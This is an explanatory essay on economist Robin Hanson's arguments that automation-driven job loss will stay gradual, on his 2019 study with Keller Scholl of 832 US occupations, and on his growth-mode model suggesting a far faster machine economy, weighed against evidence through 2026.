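# Robin Hanson on automation, jobs and long-run economic growth

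## Hanson's argument that job loss to machines will stay gradual

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He worked in computing before economics. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at the aerospace company Lockheed and at NASA. He worked on artificial intelligence there from 1985 to 1993. Much of his later research concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

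Hanson expects no automation revolution soon. He thinks machines will keep taking over jobs at roughly the pace of past decades. He also expects machines to do nearly all work eventually, and his model of past growth eras suggests that the world economy could then double in weeks or months. These views are compatible because they concern different periods, though readers often think they contradict each other. Hanson has usually put the start of very fast growth a long way off.

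Three terms recur in the debate. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Technological unemployment is a lasting loss of work because machines do it more cheaply. A country can automate a great deal with very little technological unemployment if displaced workers find other work. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, though official measures differ in what they count.

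### The 47% estimate

Alarm about jobs was high in the mid-2010s, much of it because *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing those they felt surest about. The group read each occupation's task descriptions in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Frey and Osborne then took nine O\*NET scores for abilities and conditions they thought would be difficult for machines, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They trained a statistical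 classifier on these scores and the labels, and used it to compute a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the dataset. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% in those below 0.3.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and tested how well it predicted the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times, and the best version scored nearly 0.9, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the score measures agreement with the researchers' opinions, so it could not show that those opinions were right. Hanson objected that an estimate built on subjective labels, with almost no explanation of how the researchers chose them, was a poor basis for expecting catastrophe.

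The model's estimates also sometimes differed from the researchers' labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* notes that the researchers had labeled restaurant servers as safe, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, count this as a success for the model because a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016, though one chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation.

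In the same article, Osborne and Frey insist that the 47% was only an estimate of how many jobs were technically exposed, not a prediction. Their 2013 paper includes that disclaimer, but in it they also suggest reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, with high-risk occupations likely to go "relatively soon", so readers had some reason for alarm. Later studies by researchers at Mannheim and at the OECD put the exposed share at 9% and 14%. Osborne and Frey thought those figures far too low, and noted that agriculture employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs under 2% now. That decline supports Hanson's argument at least as well as theirs, since it took a century.

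### An even spread of jobs

Hanson made this argument in *This Time Isn't Different*, a 2014 post whose central passage appears in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*. He wrote that in each earlier boom, people announced that machines would soon put everyone out of work, but displacement continued slowly. Optimists in 2014 cited cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, and Hanson replied that most of the earlier booms had those too. He had been caught up in one himself in the 1980s, when he left graduate school in physics to work on AI.

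Past false alarms do not prove that the next alarm is false, so Hanson also proposed a mechanism. In it, each job has a threshold, the level of machine ability at which a machine displaces the worker, and these thresholds are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude. In a hypothetical case where machines improve tenfold every five years and the thresholds are spread evenly over twenty orders of magnitude, each five-year step displaces one-twentieth of all jobs, or 1% a year. In general, if machines gain *g* orders of magnitude a year and the thresholds cover *W* of them, the share of jobs displaced each year is *g*/*W*, so total job loss grows only linearly while machine ability grows exponentially.

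Hanson (2015) gave evidence for gradual job loss in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots* for the magazine Reason. Ford, a software engineer and businessman, feared that automating many jobs might take about the same computing power, so that falling hardware prices would displace them all at once. Hanson answered that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement held "pretty steady". If jobs had clumped together in the computing power they required, there should have been bursts of displacement during that time. He saw no particular reason to expect a large clump just ahead.

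Hanson's argument relies on his impression that automation has displaced jobs at a steady rate, which he had not measured. A few paragraphs later in the review, he says that he would like to see a time series of past displacement rates, and that an unusually high and rising rate would worry him. He and Keller Scholl later tried to provide such a measurement for US jobs between 1999 and 2019. But a record of the thresholds already passed cannot show how the remaining ones are spaced. When Hanson made a similar case in 2011, a reply on the economics blog Econlib (2011) said that a long S-curve, which starts slowly and then steepens, can look like a straight line to someone near the bottom.

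Ford also cited the stagnation of median US wages since about 1970 and the fall in the labour share since about 2000, though Hanson noted that Ford admitted other plausible causes, such as demographics and regulation. Ford spent far more of the book on demonstrations of technology such as self-driving cars, translation software and IBM's quiz-show champion Watson. Hanson gave these little weight because several generations had seen AI demos that improved just as impressively on earlier systems, and because promoters tend to exaggerate how quickly and broadly change will follow.

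Hanson thinks that even a big burst of automation would not cause mass unemployment. People who lose jobs to robots move to jobs that robots cannot yet do, as they have for centuries and as labour economics predicts. Ford thought this was becoming less possible because new firms such as Google and Facebook employ few people relative to their sales. Hanson asked why old industries could not hire more workers instead. He accepts that workers can keep moving only while there are plenty of jobs that machines cannot do, and he agrees that robots will probably take nearly all jobs in the long run. He disagreed with Ford about how soon this would happen, and had placed bets on the timing.

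### Asking the researchers

Hanson relied on an informal survey to estimate the timing. When he met AI researchers with about twenty years in a subfield, he asked how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. He asked about the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that redefining it around its successes would not inflate the answer. A typical answer was 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries. A broadly capable AI would need most subfields to reach human level, so Hanson expected it to take longer still.

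The individual answers, which he collected from 2012 to 2017 in *AI Progress Estimate*, varied much more than the summary suggests. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping, and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings thought that constraint satisfaction, the search for solutions that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level twenty years earlier.

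Hanson had only about fifteen respondents, and larger samples gave very different results. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, uses the answers Hanson collected to calculate a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI. The same method gives 36 years when applied to 107 responses from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Hanson suggested that his respondents had more experience. Restricting the 2016 sample to people with at least twenty years in their field raises the estimate to 142 years, though only eight people qualified. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that direct forecasts of human-level AI clustered at thirty or forty years, and wondered whether Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields or people who were hard to impress.

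The survey's evidence on acceleration is weaker. Four of the nine respondents with a recorded view on it saw progress speeding up. Three of those four answered in 2015 and 2016, after the Ford review appeared, and said the change had occurred in the previous two to five years.

A deeper problem is that straight-line extrapolation can greatly overestimate the time remaining when growth is exponential. A quantity that doubles every two years is at about 3% of its target ten years before reaching it. Someone who had watched it for thirty years by then, and extrapolated as Hanson did, would expect to wait another nine centuries. Hanson could reply that researchers judge distance on something closer to a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. But then his estimate of centuries assumes that the inputs keep multiplying as before. If computing power doubled every two years,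 it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years and by a factor of about 10<sup>60</sup> in four centuries, which is impossible under known physics.

The estimate for language is the most clearly outdated. At the rate of progress Cardie reported in 2013, the field would have needed another eighty years, but by 2025 a language model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science.

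### Large pipes and small ones

In December 2016, when deep learning was in fashion, Hanson published *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* on Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine an improvement in pipes. If it makes all pipes cheaper, the gain could rival everything the world spends on pipes, and most of that gain may come from small pipes. If it costs so much per metre that only the very largest pipes justify it, it will produce some spectacular pipes but only a modest total gain.

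Hanson argued that deep learning suited large problems with plentiful data and required scarce, skilled staff, while most of the value in prediction came from using simple methods on small datasets. He quoted his own most popular tweet, which passed on an expert's opinion that most firms wanting advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is one of the oldest and simplest tools in statistics. Hanson thought that firms following the fashion were using expensive methods on problems too small for them, and that the waste might outweigh the gains from the few big successes.

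He also proposed a test of his view. A technology about to automate half of all jobs would create value equal to a substantial part of the world economy, so its early years should bring huge new revenues across a wide range of uses, and share prices should already reflect them. People close to the work told him the opposite. Self-driving vehicles might displace most drivers within a few decades, but that would fall within the historical range. Job loss would clearly exceed that range only if ten more occupations of that size were displaced in the same period. He concluded that the technology could not "remake the world economy in two decades", a claim that runs to the end of 2036, and that a boom built on such hopes must soon bust.

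The premise of Hanson's argument failed first, when general pre-trained models appeared. A developer trains such a model once on a vast body of text and then rents it out to anyone. The developer pays for the data and the expertise, and a small firm with a few dozen invoices to sort can describe the job in plain English. OpenAI fully released GPT-3, an early model of this kind, in November 2021, five years after Hanson's essay.

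Prices have since fallen far enough to make very small jobs worth doing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in under eighteen months. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and more slowly on games than on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two mathematics tests, so the exact multiple is uncertain. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

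Hanson's essay gave little reason to expect advanced AI to pay in a small office that does varied work, but Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, describes a possible exception. Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, an office of about 35 people who write reports and advise the president. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He offers this as an arguable opinion, and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of it.

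Cheaper AI also affects the even-spread argument, because *g*/*W* rises with *g*. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI is falling six times as fast as the price of computing itself. If that rate applied to the whole range of work, machines would displace jobs several times faster than they have so far in the computer age, even if jobs were spread perfectly evenly. Many jobs are also more likely to share a threshold when one model can draft contracts, write code and answer customers, which is the clump Ford worried about. But it is far from certain that the rate applies to all work, because prices for benchmark scores track the cost of abilities that machines already have, not how many jobs those abilities cover.

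The bust has not come. Epoch AI estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Hanson's test was revenue rather than spending, but an increase this large indicates that the industry is not in retreat.

The delay between building a capable model and changing a workplace still favours Hanson's argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones; when they had AI agents write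 research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. In November 2026, Epoch AI similarly found that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's work met the standard it sets for employees. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. One way to read this is that an occupation usually includes both kinds of task.

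Hanson's 2014 case for gradual change was different. He held that machines would have to become vastly better before they could displace most workers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect machines to keep improving quickly but firms, professions and regulators to slow their adoption. Hanson did mention such obstacles in the pipe essay, including costly reorganisations and departments that will not give up control of their data, but his forecast did not depend on them. If he is right that jobs lie evenly along a very long scale of difficulty, no backlog of automatable work will form. If firms are instead slow to use what machines can already do, a backlog will build up, and how fast it clears will depend on how quickly organisations learn to change, which is hard to predict from seventy years of falling computer prices.

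## The study of 832 US occupations, 1999 to 2019

Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like more work tracking the automation of US jobs, as a possible proxy for progress in AI. He attempted this himself with Keller Scholl of the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Their 2019 paper, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, analysed 1,505 ratings of how automated 832 US occupations were between 1999 and 2019. The journal Economics Letters published a much shorter version in 2020.

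In a blog post, *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual*, Hanson argued that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so if an automation revolution was under way by 2019, recent data should contain signs of it. Automation should have increased faster than before, reached different kinds of jobs, or begun to cut pay and employment where it increased.

### The ratings and what predicts them

The ratings come from O\*NET, which relies mostly on surveys. For each occupation, surveyors usually question 20 to 40 people who do the job (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020, *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*). One question is "How automated is your current job?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The answers come mostly from the workers themselves, though Scholl and Hanson call them expert reports. Each annual release updates only about a hundred occupations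 and carries forward the old ratings for the rest. The 1,505 ratings average fewer than two per occupation over twenty years, so a measured change is usually the difference between two surveys.

Scholl and Hanson tested how well other facts about an occupation predict its rating. They scored each set of predictors by R², the fraction of the variance in the ratings that a statistical model accounts for:

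R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from guessing the average every time)

A model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

They began with pay and employment. In simple theory, firms gain most from automating jobs that are well paid and employ many people, because the savings are larger for a similar development cost. Higher pay and employment did predict more automation, as did higher scores on two measures that other groups had devised to forecast which jobs would be automated next. But together these four predictors had an R² of only about 0.15, which makes the typical error just 8% smaller than guessing the average would. The best 25 O\*NET job features had an R² of about 0.55, which makes the error about a third smaller than guessing the average would. Pay, employment and the two forecasting scores added little once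 the model included those features. The total number of job features is 153 in Hanson's post and 251 in the working paper's later abstract, but in both the best 25 explain more than half the variance.

The strongest predictor of automation was "Pace Determined By Speed Of Equipment". Highly repetitive jobs and jobs in controlled indoor environments also tended to be more automated, while jobs that require creative thinking, mathematics or close physical contact with people tended to be less automated. Some of the high R² is unsurprising, since a worker whose pace depends on a conveyor belt already works with automation and will probably report it. The predictors did not change over the twenty years. This is more informative, because different features should have started to matter if machine learning had begun to automate a new kind of work.

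Research on low-wage jobs in the same period points to more change. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, inferred what machines can do from the jobs that disappeared after minimum wage increases, which give employers more reason to replace low-wage workers. They found that automation had accelerated since the financial crisis and spread to a broader set of jobs, reducing employment in both routine mental and routine manual work. Demand for jobs that involve dealing with people increased. Both studies could be right if the acceleration affected too few of the 832 occupations to change the overall pattern.

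### Automation as a colonisation wave

Scholl and Hanson found one large change. On average, job features had become more suitable for automation, enough to raise automation by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift that size would move an occupation from the middle of the ranking to about the 63rd percentile.

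In *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson (2019) compared this to settlers spreading across a continent. In the United States, people cleared land mainly near existing settlements, because a farm needed neighbours to buy its crops and sell it supplies. The features that made a plot attractive changed little for generations, but more plots acquired them as the frontier approached.

Hanson also thinks that automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. Two tasks are neighbours if the same person usually does both, or if one passes information or objects to the other. Automating the first tends to standardise what it passes on and make the surroundings more controlled. For example, handwritten orders are hard for software to process, but once customers order through a web form, each order arrives in fixed fields and a program can check the stock and print the label. This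 would explain why the pace of equipment is such a good predictor, since people whose pace is set by equipment work right next to a machine.

The idea changes Hanson's case for gradual job loss. In his 2014 argument, a job survives until machines become good enough to do it. In the colonisation account, existing technology may already be able to do much of the work, but firms cannot automate it until they have standardised the tasks around it. That implies a backlog of work that could be automated, and it moves Hanson closer to those who expect organisations to set the pace. Hanson agreed with a commenter on the post that an uneven landscape would make the process lumpier, as when settlers cross a mountain and reach a good valley. Language models might be such a case, because they can work from rambling emails and scanned invoices, so a firm may not have to standardise the neighbouring tasks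 first.

Other O\*NET figures fit the story less well. Freeman and colleagues compared 371 occupations, which covered about 60% of US employment, in 2005 and 2015. The share of workers who said that equipment largely determined their pace, the best single predictor of automation, fell from 18.6% to 16.5%. Both results can be true, because Scholl and Hanson's shift combines many features over a longer period.

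### Drifting standards

The average reported level of automation did not change significantly between 1999 and 2019. This is hard to reconcile with the shift in job features. If those features predicted automation as well as before, and had shifted in the direction associated with more of it, the ratings should have risen too. One possible explanation is that workers' standards for rating automation changed. In the announcement post, Hanson quotes the paper's acknowledgement that the authors could not rule this out, and that if it happened, automation "may have increased greatly".

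Sampson's later *Predicting Job Automation* (2024) makes drift more plausible. Sampson compared O\*NET's 2011 and 2023 automation ratings for 397 occupations that surveyors had revisited. The rating fell in 61% of them and rose in 38%, with an average drop of 0.12 points on the five-point scale. Few people would conclude that American work became less automated in those years. Sampson suggests that a typist might once have counted a word processor as automation but now sees it as an ordinary part of the job, and that the most automated jobs disappear and so drop out of the survey.

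Freeman and colleagues partly test the second explanation. The share of workers who called their jobs highly or completely automated fell from 17.4% in 2005 to 14.3% in 2015. Nearly all of that decline came from changes within occupations rather than from automated occupations shrinking relative to others. Drifting standards for what counts as automated would produce this pattern, but so would the loss of the most automated positions within each occupation.

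This makes the flat average weak evidence that automation did not speed up. The result about predictors is more robust, because if everyone's standards rose by a similar amount, all ratings would fall together, and the same features would still distinguish more automated jobs from less automated ones.

### Whether workers have little to fear

The boldest claim in Scholl and Hanson's abstract is that "workers have little to fear" if an automation revolution comes, because increases in automation had predicted neither pay nor employment. Only one of the six statistical terms they examined was significant, and it suggested that employment rises with automation. Using a different method, Freeman and colleagues similarly found that an occupation's level of automation in 2005 explained less than 1% of the variation in how its share of employment changed over the next decade.

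Noisy measurement could produce the same result, however. When researchers measure a cause with random error, the effect they estimate shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case,

estimated effect = true effect × (variance of the true changes) / (variance of the true changes + variance of the noise)

The problem is worse for changes than for levels, because the difference between two surveys contains the errors of both, while the true change may be small. Sampson found that high ratings in 2011 tended to fall and low ones tended to rise. Some of that may be real, but chance errors in samples of about thirty people would produce the same pattern.

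Even with perfect measurement, an average near zero could conceal large effects in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. If machines take over the simple tasks in an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. If machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls. Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. The pattern held, and their main example is a pair of clerical jobs that computers transformed:

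| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over much of the basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their work, such as checking prices, and kept the counting and stocking. An average over many such occupations might show no effect of automation on pay, even though experienced inventory clerks had good reason to worry. Scholl and Hanson tested whether other job features altered the effect of automation, and Hanson allowed that automation may have effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots. But they had no measure of whether machines had taken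 over the expert tasks.

The type of machine matters too. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in 2019 that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in local labour markets. In *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (2022), Dillender and Forsythe studied office software using more than eight million job advertisements from 2007 and 2010 to 2016. Where use of the software was one standard deviation higher, employment in office support jobs was about one percentage point lower, but the share of the population in work was about one point higher. They attribute the difference between robots and software to the fact that robots typically replace a factory worker completely, whereas a secretary operates the software and can take on more skilled work.

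All of the extra employment from office software went to college-educated women. Pay rose by over 3% for graduates in office support, but outside those occupations it fell by about 1% for graduates and 4% for non-graduates. Dillender and Forsythe could detect these losses because they compared whole local economies. Scholl and Hanson compared occupations, so they would miss harm that automation in one occupation does to workers in another.

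They would also miss people who lose out while their occupation holds steady. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, linked the text of patents to US records of individual workers' earnings. Workers more exposed to labour-saving technology later earned less, in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs and across age groups.

The claim is weakest where it extrapolates from the past to the future. Between 1999 and 2019, displaced workers could still move to the many jobs that machines could not do. A revolution in automation could make such jobs scarce, and two decades without one provide little evidence about what would happen then.

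### Evidence since 2019

In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, written when Economics Letters accepted the study in 2020, Hanson complained that it had received "zero media attention" while alarming forecasts kept making the news. He doubted that peer review would help, because he thought journalists covered hype and ignored corrections unless someone prestigious made them. The study also drew much less academic attention than Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, which had over 12,000 citations by 2023, by Sampson's count. The Scholl and Hanson working paper has had about 1,500 downloads from its main repository.

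In May 2025 Hanson added a note to that post saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data did not change the results much. He gave no figures. The extra years would run to about 2024. Because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and O\*NET updates only about a ninth of its occupations a year, most ratings in a 2024 release would predate widespread use of language models.

There is good reason to expect the old predictors of automation to fail eventually. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether AI, or older machines without AI, could do each of 19,200 O\*NET tasks unaided. Older automation mostly threatened manual jobs such as operating textile machines, while AI threatened jobs that demand more thinking, including economics and engineering. Mathematics and creative thinking predicted that a job was hard to automate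 in Scholl and Hanson's data, but they might come to predict that it is exposed. These are a model's judgments about what is technically possible and do not show that firms have replaced anyone.

The most discussed evidence of actual job losses concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. In their August 2026 revision, with data through June, the gap was 19%. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss. The declines were concentrated where AI substitutes for human tasks. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing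 them, and base pay had barely adjusted.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe these patterns as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap narrows when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the effect is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes other possible causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. With extra controls for such factors, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024. AI is a more believable cause by then, because the models were better and more firms used them.

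National unemployment figures are less alarming. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. Unemployment among recent graduates has risen more, by 1.6 points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual jump when that year's graduates entered the job market in June, July and August. They also found no significant increase when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively searching. These results are consistent with the payroll findings, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead still counts as employed.

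Broader measures also show little unusual change. A Brookings analysis found that the mix of occupations had changed over the past three years about as fast as it did after commercial computing arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) found in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that occupations in which AI was most applicable had gained both jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. Those years include the pandemic and end before the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

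French evidence is similar to the American payroll data. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

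Scholl and Hanson's method would be slow to detect a change of this kind. O\*NET surveys people who already have jobs, so it has no answers from people whom firms decided not to hire. Their employment figures also combine all ages, so if experienced workers keep their jobs while firms hire fewer beginners, an occupation's total may hardly change for several years.

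## Growth modes and the prospect of a much faster economy

The occupational surveys cover twenty years, but Hanson based his long-run forecast on a record of two million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modelled the history of world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. He found a few long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. The three so far are hunting, farming and industry. If a fourth follows the same pattern, the world economy will double in weeks.

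### Fitting two million years of growth

Nobody measured world product until the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier values from population, reasoning that output per person hardly changes when people live near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De Long's series, which came from forty-year-old speculation, with newer estimates that draw on genetic evidence. The resulting series has 54 data points.

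He first fitted a sum of four exponentials. Three had natural interpretations as hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 230,000, 860 and 15 years. The fourth doubled every 58 years and matched nothing obvious in history. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry.

Hanson therefore tried a CES combination (constant elasticity of substitution), a formula that economists use to join two sectors. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, the total is

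(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

With *a* = 1, this is the plain sum. With a very large *a*, the total is the bigger of the two, so the switch is instant. The total grows at a weighted average of the two modes' rates, where the new mode's weight is *y*<sup>*a*</sup>/(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>). With *a* near zero, that weight rises slowly even if the new mode is much faster, so the switch is very slow.

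The May 2000 version of the paper gives these results for the CES model. The last column shows how fast the economy would double in the next mode if growth sped up as much as it did with the mode in that row.

| Mode | Doubling time | Halvings of the previous doubling time | *a* | Next mode's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 7.3 | – | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 weeks |
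| Industry | 6.3 years | 7.2 | 0.094 | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson takes a value of *a* above 1 to mean that the new mode replaced the old one, as when farmers competed with hunters for land and labour. He takes a value below 1 to mean that the modes complemented each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques improved farming. With the fitted values, farming's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, only 1% of the time the hunting economy took to double. Industry's weight takes about 430 years, nearly half the time the farming economy took to double.

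The step from farming to industry shows how the last column is calculated. The doubling time fell from 909 years to 6.3, a factor of about 144, or 7.2 halvings. Another fall of that size would reduce 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, to 2.3 weeks. The figure for hunting uses an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson acknowledges that this is not obviously growth in world product.

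Hanson called the agreement between the three answers "remarkably precise", but it depends on his choice of formula. The sum of exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. Applying the same method to it gives answers ranging from under three weeks to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years", though he said the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

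The dates are even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. Hanson also sketched a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

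To check both models, Hanson fitted them to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the next century with the record. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it estimated that industry would overtake the old mode in about 2060, rather than 2020 as it does with the full data. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed between the two fits, so Hanson concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than transition dates.

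By 1900, however, the Industrial Revolution was well under way, and the models only had to extend a change already in the data. Forecasting industry from inside the farming era would be harder. Hanson's rule, applied in that era, gives a doubling time of four to six years for the next mode. That is close to the fitted 6.3, but the world economy has never sustained a doubling time much below 15. The CES model also implies that growth should still be rising, to nearly 6% a year by 2026, but actual world growth has been closer to 3%.

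### Why machines might cause the jump

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from the same period, offers a reason why growth should jump again, which the pattern in past growth rates does not. Machines have mostly complemented workers so far. When machines do their part of a job better, the human part becomes more valuable and wages rise. But on any single task a machine can also substitute for a person. Once a machine that can do most jobs costs no more than a worker, firms can build as much labour as they want. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, whereas the machine workforce can grow as fast as demand for it.

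In the simplest version of the model, steady growth follows this formula:

growth = (*t* + *h* × *n* + *m* × *p*) / (1 − *k* − *m*)

Here *t* is the growth rate of general technology, *n* is the growth rate of the human population and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters are weights, roughly the shares of output that go to human labour (*h*), computers (*m*) and other capital (*k*). Hanson set *t* at 1% a year, *n* at 1.5% and *k* at 0.5, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35%.

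Before machine intelligence, *h* is 0.25 and *m* is 0.02. The formula gives 2.07% / 0.48, or 4.3% growth a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. When machines take over human work, *h* drops to zero and *m* rises to 0.27. The formula gives 10.4% / 0.23, or 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. The numerator rises fivefold because labour now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the denominator halves because the economy can manufacture more of what it needs to grow.

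Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, and some are. For example, technology in this version improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. When he let it improve with production experience, lowering *h* from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. Because a change of one percentage point matters this much, the model can show that very fast growth is possible but is a poor guide to how fast. Other assumptions favor fast growth, since firms build machines and factories instantly and nothing wears out. Even so, the main result, a doubling time of 18 months, is more than thirty times as long as the two weeks Hanson extrapolated from history.

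He combined the two arguments for a wider audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He described human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. For centuries the sea has crept up a slope, covering a few tasks at a time, but if it reached a wide plateau, a small further rise would cover a huge number of them. The plateau is the clump of jobs that Ford feared. Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a flood was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular scanned brain, because an emulation would be about as good as a person at nearly everything. Growth would accelerate because firms could make workers quickly, those workers would keep getting cheaper, and a faster-growing economy would put more resources into improving computers.

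In the article, Hanson says that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the current 15-year doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the published opening was too bold. It presents him as expecting a discontinuity, but he noted on his blog that in his last draft he had written only that the economy "may follow" one.

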